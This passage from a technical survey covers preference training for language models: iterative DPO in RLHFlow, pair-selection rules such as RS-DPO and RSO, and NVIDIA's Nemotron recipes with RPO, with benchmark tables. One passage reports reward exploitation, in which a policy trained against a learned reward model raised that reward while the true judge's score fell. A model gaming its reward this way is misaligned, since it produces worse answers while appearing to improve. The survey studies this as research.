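*RLHF Workflow* gives $n$ as 8 where it explains the pairing and as 16 where it counts the generated answers, perhaps because the team drew eight at each temperature. If $n$ is 16, each iteration generates 320,000 answers and yields at most 20,000 pairs.

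Each iteration continued from the latest policy instead of starting again from the SFT model. This halved the training time, and the team saw no loss of quality. The reference policy never changed. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), from the same group, explains that with a fixed reference, every iteration solves the same KL-penalized problem, which keeps the policy near the SFT model. If the reference is updated to the latest policy each time, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each iteration but not how far it moves in total. In the group's math experiments, updating the reference gave better results on tests that resembled the training data, but the group expects a fixed reference to do more to prevent forgetting on other tasks.

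### Why the two answers should come from different policies

Two answers sampled in the same way from one policy are often so similar that comparing them provides little information. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a loop that uses two policies. The *main agent* writes one answer and is the best policy according to the comparisons collected so far. The *enhancer* writes the other, and the developer chooses this policy to differ from the main agent where those comparisons leave the most doubt.

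The analysis assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, $\phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights. The value of comparing the main agent $\pi^1$ with another policy $\pi^2$ is then

$$\Gamma(\pi^1, \pi^2) = c\,\big\| \mathbb{E}_{\pi^1}\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^2}\phi(x,y) \big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v},$$

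where $c$ is a constant and the matrix $\Sigma$ accumulates the feature differences in all earlier pairs. $\Gamma$ is large when the two policies differ in a way that earlier pairs seldom did. Suppose that every earlier pair set a long correct answer against a short correct one. The developer can estimate how much judges value length, but not how much they value correctness. Comparing answers A and D about autumn leaves, one true and one false, would therefore be more useful than another comparison of lengths.

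The enhancer maximizes $\Gamma$ subject to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^2 \,\|\, \pi^1) \le \Gamma$, so the expected information limits how far it may move from the main agent. Xiong and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about $d$ rounds and a number of comparisons proportional to $d^2/\epsilon^2$ are enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the best KL-penalized policy. The developer doesn't need an initial dataset with good coverage. The number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward rather than that of the language model, which they consider an advantage of training a reward model.

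Nobody has an exact formula for $\Gamma$ when the model is a neural network, so developers look for simple ways to make the two policies differ. Anthropic compared answers from different training checkpoints, and Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2. The second policy can also be best-of-$n$, which stays within the distance limit because best-of-8 has a divergence of at most 1.20 from the policy it samples. RLHFlow widens the difference further by pairing best-of-8 with worst-of-8.

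This substitute fits the theory only loosely, because a large reward gap is different from high uncertainty. The reward model already gives A a 95% chance of beating D, so a human judgment on that pair would usually confirm the prediction. RLHFlow used the same fixed reward model to rank the answers and label the pair, instead of asking a person, so the loop collected no new information about what people prefer. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues classify RAFT and PPO with a fixed reward model as offline methods, even though both sample new answers. RLHFlow would count as offline too.

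The RLHFlow team instead conjectures that such labels help the policy because a reward model usually generalizes better to unfamiliar answers than a policy does. This fits the common observation that recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one.

### Results against SFT, offline DPO and Meta's model

RLHFlow's main tests of conversation all use GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers beat those of an earlier GPT-4 model on 805 prompts, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts from real users, without correcting for length. In MT-Bench, the judge rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The other six rows of the table show accuracy on academic benchmarks.

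| Benchmark | SFT | Offline DPO | RLHFlow | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 | 8.16 |
| GSM8K (math) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
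| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 43.9 |
| ARC (science) | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 59.5 |

Iterative DPO scored 8.8 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.7 points higher on Arena-Hard. Besides using older answers, the offline run made one pass over Nectar, a different public dataset, so the prompts, the judge and the amount of training also differed. Later experiments control for these three differences.

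The academic scores show little forgetting. Compared with the SFT model, the RLHFlow model lost 0.6 and 1.5 points on the two coding tests and gained on the other four tests. Offline DPO had much the same pattern, so sampling fresh answers made little difference to these scores.

Meta released Llama-3-8B-Instruct in April 2024 after training it with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. RLHFlow's model, trained only on public data, beat it on all three conversation tests, a strong result for a small team. But the result still depended partly on Meta's post-training, because RLHFlow's reward model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 had also judged many of the comparisons used to train the reward model, which may have raised RLHFlow's scores on tests where GPT-4 is the judge.

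Other versions of the model scored higher, reaching 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but their academic scores dropped significantly. The team chose the published model after people checked its answers to randomly selected prompts.

### The reward model and the length penalty

The first models wrote much longer answers than the SFT model, so the team tried subtracting a charge for length before ranking:

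$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.001\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters. An answer with 300 extra characters then needs a reward 0.3 higher to tie. In another run the team replaced its reward model with UltraRM-13B, an older public model with a stronger preference for length. The average correlation between reward and length was 0.19 for UltraRM and 0.06 for RLHFlow's own model.

| Ranking | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Relative length | GSM8K | HumanEval |
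|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 1.00 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| The same with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 0.58 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 1.14 | 78.9 | 63.7 |

Changing the reward model moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.6 points, more than the gain over offline DPO. With UltraRM, the iterative run scored below offline DPO. The loop's results are limited by the quality of its reward model, and UltraRM was poor at evaluating reasoning, with 62.4% accuracy on RewardBench. Dong and colleagues mention that it could favor code with many comments, which people found useless.

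The length penalty raised RLHFlow's AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.8 points and lowered its Arena-Hard score by 7.0. Since only AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, some of RLHFlow's advantage on Arena-Hard probably came from longer responses.

### Runs with the best answer alone

None of the RLHFlow runs trains on the best answers alone, so the paper's tables don't show how much of the benefit comes from adding the worst answer and how much comes from sampling, scoring and repeating, which RAFT also does.

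The group's 2023 paper compares the methods more directly. Xiong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, used UltraRM as the judge and sampled eight answers per prompt. Iterative DPO overtook both RAFT and offline DPO in its second iteration and finished well ahead of them on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-corrected win rate of 24.2%. Its uncorrected rate was 30.5%, a sign that UltraRM had again encouraged long answers. The result supports using pairs, but it comes from one model, one judge and one benchmark.

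The difference may be smaller on mathematics. In a blog post from the RLHFlow project, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with iterative DPO and with RAFT, using rules instead of a reward model to score answers. The model card for the project, *Online-DPO-R1*, describes both methods as comparable to PPO.

### Three rules for building pairs

RLHFlow's rule reduces 8 or 16 scored answers to one pair. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, at Amazon, keep every pair with a large enough gap. For a chosen answer with score $r_i$ and a rejected one with score $r_j$, the condition is

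$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the chosen answer. A threshold $\eta$ of 0.85 requires a gap of at least 1.73, compared with 1.39 for 0.80 and 2.20 for 0.90.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* argues that because DPO estimates the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from comparisons, the compared answers should come from that policy. Human preference datasets contain other models' answers, and sampling from the SFT model gives answers from the policy before DPO training. The paper's method, statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), therefore selects answers before pairing them. It draws 64 answers from the SFT model and accepts each with the probability given earlier, $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$. It goes through the candidates repeatedly until it has accepted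 eight, then pairs them at random and has a ranking model label each pair.

The four answers about autumn leaves, with rewards of 1.8, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.1, form six possible pairs and show how much the rules differ.

| Rule | Pairs kept, chosen answer first |
|---|---|
| Best and worst (RLHFlow) | A–D |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.85$ | A–D, B–D |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.80$ | A–D, B–D, A–C |
| RSO, $\beta = 0.5$, two answers accepted | A–B about 95% of the time |

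RS-DPO treats B as a good answer because B appears only on the chosen side. RSO nearly always trains the model to prefer A to B, although both are good answers that differ only by a digression about maple syrup. This pair teaches the model a fine distinction if the reward model can make that distinction. Otherwise, it mostly adds noise to the training data.

The rules also weight prompts differently. RLHFlow takes one pair from almost every prompt, however close the scores, while RS-DPO can take dozens from a prompt whose answers vary widely in quality and none from one whose answers are all about equally good.

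### How RS-DPO compared with other methods

Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations, sampled 16 answers per prompt and ran one iteration of each method. They tested prompts from HH-RLHF and, with a weaker reward model, prompts from WebGPT's dataset. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates on 300 questions from the benchmark's first version, with standard errors of 2.5 to 2.8 points.

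| Method | HH-RLHF: MT-Bench | HH-RLHF: AlpacaEval | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 4.84 | 60.2 | 5.15 | 68.2 |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2 | 4.95 | 65.2 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 5.26 | 65.3 | 5.14 | 65.6 |
| DPO, best and random | 5.07 | 70.0 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best and worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |
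| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.85$ | 5.49 | 74.2 | 5.24 | 72.3 |

RS-DPO had the highest or joint highest score in every column, but its lead over the best-and-worst rule on AlpacaEval was about one standard error or less. It trained on 32,640 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 10,300 for the other rules. When the team cut RS-DPO's data to the same size, it still scored higher on MT-Bench.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gained nothing on HH-RLHF and eight points on WebGPT's prompts. With a stronger reward model on the WebGPT prompts, it reached 71.0, slightly above PPO's 69.8. The team attributes the method's weak results to the 15 discarded answers and to overfitting. Running only a single round also limits the method, as AlpacaFarm's results suggested. PPO was at a disadvantage too, because memory limits forced the team to compress both the policy and the reward model to 8 bits.

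Khaki and colleagues also describe RS-DPO as less sensitive to the reward model than PPO. On the WebGPT prompts, using the weaker reward model lowered PPO's AlpacaEval score by 4.7 points and RS-DPO's by 2.6, but the standard errors are large enough that both drops could be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.80, RS-DPO scored five points higher with the weaker reward model.

### How RSO compared with other methods

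The RSO paper trained a small, 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues. A large language model judged how often the small model's output beat the reference text. In a separate evaluation, people chose the best of three outputs, one from each DPO version.

| Method | Summaries, AI judge | Dialogues, AI judge | Summaries, people's choice | Dialogues, people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
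| RAFT, one round | 53.8% | 25.0% | – | – |
| DPO on human pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| DPO on SFT samples | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

On dialogues, most of the gain came from replacing the human pairs with the model's own samples, labeled by the ranking model. RSO's selection step added only 1.4 points according to the AI judge, but human raters saw a larger benefit from it on both tasks. For summaries, human raters also preferred the outputs of the model trained on human pairs to those of the model trained on plain SFT samples, contrary to the AI judge.

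The experiments did not include PPO, and RAFT ran for only one round. In a test of $\beta$, 0.5 worked better than 0, 0.05 or 5. At zero, RSO keeps the eight highest-scoring answers, so selecting purely by reward score worked less well than leaving some room for chance. A knockout tournament among all 64 SFT samples, which also favors high scores, came close to RSO on summaries, at 71.1%.

Xiong and colleagues found a practical weakness in RSO. If the best answer scores 1 point above a typical one and $\beta$ is 0.1, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so 64 candidates are far too few to imitate the optimal policy. They propose lowering $\beta$ in stages, training a policy at each stage and sampling the next candidates from it. With 11 stages, the acceptance rate rises to about 40%.

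They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, with UltraRM as the true reward. Offline DPO reached a reward of 2.15, ordinary RSO 2.25 and the staged version 2.59. With GPT-4 as the judge, the staged version beat DPO by 37 to 24, with 39 ties. The same reasoning supports RLHFlow's loop, in which each policy generates better candidates for training the next.

### Later tests of the best-and-worst rule

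Drawing more samples improves the best answer but makes the worst one stranger. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised $n$ from 5 to 200 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and AlpacaEval 2 scores under the best-and-worst rule fluctuated or fell. They then trained 84 policies on different combinations of high and low scores. Rejected answers usually worked best when their reward was about two standard deviations below the prompt's average, rather than at the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing these with answers two standard deviations above the average gave 48.2%, about three points more than the usual best-and-worst rule. Pairing two high-scoring answers gave only 34.6%, which counts against pairs like RSO's A and B.

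The finding hardly applies to RLHFlow. If rewards follow a bell curve, the worst of 16 answers averages 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages 2.7. Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all $n$ answers with the worst of only five, which let scores rise with $n$ up to a point.

The chosen answer may matter more than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and cites earlier work in which a random rejected answer did about as well as the worst. Khaki and colleagues' results agree on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench. When score gaps were similar in *AIR* (2025), training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore better training data than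 one scored 3 and 1, but a rule based only on gaps would treat them the same.

The simple rule remains in use. LLM-jp-4's developers sampled four answers per prompt, scored them with an open-weight OpenAI model and kept the best and worst (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). To limit the length bias RLHFlow had encountered, they dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

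## The case for a different method at each stage: NVIDIA's Nemotron recipes

The best-and-worst rule uses reward scores only to choose a pair of responses, so DPO treats a small gap in reward the same as a large one. In 2024 NVIDIA, the American chip company that also publishes open language models under the name Nemotron, included the size of the gap in the loss. The new loss came at the end of a long recipe, which trained code, general tasks and preferences in separate stages because NVIDIA had found that skills interfered with one another when it trained them all together.

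### Nemotron-4 340B

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the post-training of a 340-billion-parameter model. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, 10,000 for SFT and 10,000 (HelpSteer2) for the reward model and preference training. Language models generated more than 98% of the data.

SFT had two stages. The first used only coding examples, about 800,000 of them, because NVIDIA could not find a single data mixture that worked for all coding tasks. The second used 200,000 examples of many kinds, including 2% of the coding examples from the first stage to limit forgetting.

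At first, the developers generated data with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller public model. They trained an early checkpoint of the 340B model on this data. The resulting model was better than Mixtral, and they used it to generate data for the next version. Pretraining continued in the meantime, so each version also started from a stronger base model. In early experiments with Llama 3, by contrast, training the 405B model on data it had generated itself did not improve it.

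NVIDIA scored each synthetic dialogue with the reward model and dropped those below a fixed threshold. Best-of-$n$ instead keeps the highest-scoring answer to each question, whatever its score. Suppose the reward model rates answers A to D about autumn leaves at 3.7, 3.4, 2.1 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, with the same gaps between them as before. Best-of-4 keeps only A, while a threshold of 3 keeps A and B. If the best answer to a harder question scores 2.6, best-of-4 still keeps it, but the threshold removes the question from the data.

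NVIDIA also generated these dialogues with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so yields one answer per prompt. The filter could therefore remove a bad answer but not replace it with a better one. It probably favored easy prompts too. In NVIDIA's tests, Mixtral's answers to synthetic prompts scored higher on average than its answers to real users' prompts, so applying the same threshold to both would remove more answers to real users' prompts.

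A threshold works only if scores mean the same thing for every prompt. The scores from NVIDIA's reward model do, because it was trained to predict annotators' ratings of helpfulness and four other qualities. A Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes models trained on ratings as the best choice for filtering SFT data, and says Bradley-Terry models can only pick the better answers to a given prompt.

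### DPO, then three iterations of RPO

For the preference pairs, NVIDIA sampled answers from several intermediate models. It used a program or known solution to identify the correct answer where one was available. For other prompts, it first used a language model to compare the answers, then switched to its reward model, which was right on 87% of hard-to-separate pairs in RewardBench, compared with 54% for the language model.

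The DPO stage used 160,000 pairs. As training continued, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, even when the chosen answer was good, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA added a small SFT loss on the chosen answer, much as Meta did for Llama 3. This loss would also teach the model to copy poor chosen answers, so when there was no known solution to check against, the team kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a high reward.

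The last stage used reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), NVIDIA's variant of DPO, on 300,000 pairs chosen with a looser quality filter. The team ran it three times, each time using the previous result as both the starting point and the reference policy, whereas RLHFlow kept its reference policy fixed.

| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
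| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (math) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| IFEval, single instructions | 53.8 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 86.1 |

Code SFT raised HumanEval from the base model's 57.3 to 70.7. General SFT then lowered it by 4.2 points but produced large gains on the other benchmarks. DPO changed every score by less than one point. The first RPO iteration raised the stricter IFEval score by 16.5 points, and the next two added little. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its drop and recovery during RPO mean that the model solved four fewer problems and then eight more.

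The table isn't enough to conclude that RPO is far better than DPO, because the RPO stage also used nearly twice as many pairs and a looser filter, and it started from a model already trained with DPO. NVIDIA reports no run that continued with DPO on the same 300,000 pairs.

### How RPO uses the reward gap

NVIDIA's complaint about DPO concerned pairs in which the rejected answer was only slightly worse. DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers, so the model "unlearns" a good answer for having come second. To see why, write $a$ for the gap that the policy itself implies:

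$$a = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(a)$, which falls for as long as $a$ grows. RPO gives $a$ a target, the gap between the two rewards multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

$$b = \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns both gaps into probabilities. The reward model gives the chosen answer a chance $\sigma(b)$ of winning, and the policy implies a chance $\sigma(a)$. RPO's loss is the KL divergence between these two chances:

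$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

It reaches zero when $a = b$ and rises again if $a$ exceeds $b$. Differentiating the two losses shows how strongly each widens the gap, which is $1 - \sigma(a)$ for DPO and $\sigma(b) - \sigma(a)$ for RPO. The table gives these values for two pairs from the example about leaves, with $\eta = 1$, NVIDIA's setting. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

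| | A over B | A over D |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap $b$ | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Chance that A wins, $\sigma(b)$ | 57% | 95% |
| DPO loss at the start ($a = 0$) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| RPO loss at the start | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| DPO push at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RPO push at the start | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| DPO push at $a = 1$ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| RPO push at $a = 1$ | −0.16 | 0.22 |

RPO starts out almost as strong as DPO on the pair with a false answer. On the pair with two good answers, it starts out 15% as strong, and its push reverses once the gap passes 0.3.

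*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO is the special case of RPO in which the target gap is infinite. Disagreement among human labelers partly corrects this problem. If 57% of labelers pick A and 43% pick B, their labels push the gap in opposite directions, and the average DPO loss is lowest at exactly the gap RPO aims for. A reward model picks A every time, so its labels don't show that the choice was close. The case for RPO is therefore strongest for synthetic labels, which made up most of NVIDIA's.

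With $\eta = 1$, a policy that meets the target for every possible pair is the exact solution $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalized problem. But RPO also trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's errors, including their size. Like DPO, it allows both answers to become less likely, so NVIDIA kept a small SFT term in this stage too.

### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE in HelpSteer2-Preference

None of Nemotron-4's stages sampled new answers while the policy was changing. Four months later, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared DPO with two online methods, PPO and REINFORCE, starting each from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained DPO on 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. The online methods used the same prompts but sampled new answers and scored them with a reward model. REINFORCE is older and simpler than PPO, with no critic or clip. The team sampled four answers per prompt and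 used the same leave-one-out estimate as Apple.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Answer length (characters) | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 | – |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 | 16 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 | 50 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 | 64 |

Each machine has eight H100 processors. REINFORCE's lead on Arena-Hard is far larger than the margin of error, which is about three points at most. The REINFORCE-trained model's answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, which may have raised its Arena-Hard score, but it also gained 19.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Scores for knowledge, math and code hardly changed.

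Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's critic made biased forecasts and destabilized training. They searched over more settings for PPO than for the other methods, so a lack of tuning is an unlikely explanation. However, PPO used only one answer per prompt while REINFORCE used four, so the test doesn't separate the harm done by the critic from the benefit of comparing several answers.

The comparison with DPO is less even. The reward model had learned from HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings as well as from the comparisons, and DPO saw only the comparisons. DPO also trained on a fixed set of answers from other models. A fairer test would have let the reward model label fresh samples for DPO, as RLHFlow did. When the team gave PPO an older, weaker reward model, its Arena-Hard score fell from 58.6 to 49.3, a bigger difference than the one between PPO and DPO. (The weaker run also had one round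 of PPO instead of two.)

The same paper tested two ways of using annotators' grades to train a reward model. Adding a margin to the loss based on the grade, as Llama 2 did, gave an overall RewardBench score of 91.5, the same as ignoring the grades. Multiplying the loss by the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", gave 92.7. In DPO, neither method made much difference, as both versions and plain DPO scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard. This weakens the idea that DPO's main problem is ignoring the size of a preference, at least with human labels.

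### Ablations of RPO

RPO turned out to connect DPO with online reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues extended the loss from two answers to $K$ answers. Let $a_k$ be $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio of answer $k$ and $b_k$ its reward times $\eta$. One version of the loss subtracts the average of the other answers from each value, giving $\hat a_k$ and $\hat b_k$, and then penalizes the squared difference:

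$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat a_k - \hat b_k\big)^2.$$

Its gradient adjusts each answer's probability in proportion to $\hat b_k - \hat a_k$, which is the answer's reward after the KL penalty, minus the average of the same quantity over the other answers. If the answers are sampled from the current policy and $\eta = 1$, this is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

The other version, which NVIDIA recommends, keeps the KL divergence as its measure of distance. It pushes each answer by the difference between two probabilities, one computed from the rewards and one from the policy. For the answers about leaves, with their original rewards of 1.8, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.1, RLOO's first pushes are +1.6, +1.2, −0.53 and −2.27, and RPO's are +0.25, +0.12, −0.15 and −0.22. If the reward model wrongly scored D at −11 instead of −1.1, RLOO's push on D would grow to −12.2, because the other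 three rewards average 1.17, and its push on A would triple to +4.9. RPO's push on D could not go beyond −0.25. This may be why RLOO crashed during one of NVIDIA's runs, while online RPO stayed stable in all of them.

To compare the methods, the team treated Nemotron-4's reward model as the true judge. This model both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment measured how well each method scores under a given reward model, not whether people would like the answers. The team first fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on 100,000 answers from Nemotron-4. For the offline methods, it sampled answers to each of 120,000 prompts and used the best answer as the chosen one and a random answer as the rejected one. The table gives win rates against the starting model on 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

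| Method | Sampling | Answers per prompt | Reward model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline | 2 | True judge | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| RPO | Offline | 2 | True judge | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| RPO | Offline | 4 | True judge | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| RPO | Online | 4 | True judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| RLOO | Online | 4 | True judge | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| RPO | Online | 4 | Learned | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| RLOO | Online | 4 | Learned | 56.7% | 53.8% |

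Offline RPO did no better than offline DPO, even though the labels came from a reward model, which is the setting that should suit RPO best. The large gain in Nemotron-4's first RPO iteration may therefore have come more from the new data than from the new loss. But NVIDIA had also complained that DPO lowered scores on other benchmarks when it ran for too long, and this experiment did not test for that.

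Training on four answers instead of two made no clear difference offline. Online RPO, which samples new answers during training, beat offline RPO by about five points on these prompts and by more than eight on prompts like those in training. But at 70B, offline DPO beat RLOO, which is also online, so online sampling was not enough by itself. The team ran each 70B configuration only once.

Repeating the process also helped. After each iteration, the team reset the reference policy to the latest model and, for offline training, used that model to generate new data. Three iterations of online RPO raised the 70B model's win rate to 93.8%. The difference between online and offline training shrank with each iteration, which is expected if the main weakness of offline data is that it becomes outdated.

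The last two rows of the table matter most in practice, because most developers have to learn their reward model from comparisons. When Sun and colleagues trained one on the same preference pairs, online training barely improved on the starting model. The learned reward kept rising while the true judge's score fell, a clear case of reward exploitation. Offline DPO on those pairs did far better, scoring 82.2% with the 70B model, while online training reached at most 53.8%. The team used a basic method to train the reward model, so a better reward model might have closed some of the gap.

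Based on this, they recommend online training, in several iterations, for developers with a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. For developers with a steady supply of human comparisons, they recommend offline training with new comparisons collected for each iteration, as Meta did for Llama 3. Neither this study nor HelpSteer2-Preference included rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so neither offers direct evidence on whether it could have matched these methods.

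### Llama-Nemotron

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes NVIDIA's first family of open reasoning models, which consists of three models built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3. NVIDIA trained the family with a mix of selection, preference optimization and online reinforcement learning that depended on model size.

| Model | Math and science | Following instructions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, 8B | SFT | Offline RPO | SFT |
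| Super, 49B | SFT | RLOO | Online RPO |
| Ultra, 253B | SFT, then GRPO | RLOO | GRPO |

NVIDIA used other models' answers in its SFT data and selected among them. For each math problem, it generated 16 solutions with DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and dropped those with the wrong final answer. For general prompts, it sampled several answers from DeepSeek-R1 and used a reward model for rejection sampling. NVIDIA also tried rejection fine-tuning on Super because other researchers had found it useful, but left it out when it brought no gains, for which the company gives no figures. Tülu 3's developers had a similar experience, and in both cases the model had already learned from stronger models' answers.

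NVIDIA argues that a student model that learns only by imitating its teacher cannot surpass it. The Nemotron-4 report had concluded that students could surpass the model that generated their training data, but those students had also gone through preference training. Ultra's scores fit the newer view. After SFT, it scored 66.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 for its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. After all its reinforcement learning, it scored 76.0.

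The GRPO stage for reasoning sampled 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA removed prompts that Super already solved at least 75% of the time and moved from easier problems to harder ones. The stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours, or about ten days on 576 H100s. NVIDIA used it only for Ultra, partly because it took so much compute and partly because smaller models had learned more from distillation in early experiments. NVIDIA started the stage from an SFT checkpoint earlier than the best-scoring one because it had found that more SFT could make the later reinforcement learning less successful.

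The gains came with at least one large drop in performance. Users can switch off the model's long reasoning, and in that mode Ultra's score on the AIME 2024 math competition fell from 46.7 after SFT to 20.0 in the final model.

The two larger models then went through RLOO, because SFT on long reasoning had made Super noticeably worse at following instructions. A program counted how many instructions each answer satisfied. The run lasted fewer than 120 steps and also improved reasoning scores.

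For conversation, NVIDIA followed its own advice and trained Super with two iterations of online RPO. This raised Super's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1 and improved its results on every other benchmark except IFEval. The reward model had no special training in math or code, so NVIDIA speculates that this stage helped Super make better use of skills it already had. NVIDIA trained Ultra with 30 steps of GRPO instead and doesn't explain the change. It trained Nano with two rounds of offline RPO, the second on Nano's own fresh samples, which raised its IFEval score from 69.9 to 79.3 with reasoning on.

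### Nemotron Nano 2

DPO returned to NVIDIA's recipes in August 2025, this time for tool use. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA later cut down to 9 billion. The model went through three SFT stages. The first joined training examples into sequences of about 128,000 tokens, which seemed to disrupt the patterns of tool calls, so the second trained on tool use without joining examples.

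For DPO, the model attempted office tasks that need a series of tool calls, and a program checked the resulting state of a database. Successful attempts became chosen answers and failed ones became rejected answers. After each iteration, NVIDIA generated new attempts with the latest checkpoint to keep the data on-policy. Plain DPO suits this data because every attempt is marked only as a success or a failure, so all pairs have the same reward gap and the gap gives RPO no extra information.

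Other skills had their own reinforcement learning. A rule-based program rewarded the model for following instructions, and a reward model scored its conversation in a GRPO stage. To make the 9B model, NVIDIA removed parts of the network, retrained it to imitate the 12B model, and then went through the following steps:

1. DPO improved tool calls.
2. GRPO improved instruction following but lowered MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.
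3. Another short period of imitating the 12B model recovered the loss.
4. Reinforcement learning on human preferences raised Arena-Hard and lowered other scores.
5. Averaging the weights from before and after step 4 recovered most of what that step had cost.

The last step is the remedy for forgetting that Lin and colleagues had found most effective in 2023. Giving each skill its own stage also added work, since two of the five steps existed only to undo the side effects of others.

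### Nemotron 3 and the newest models

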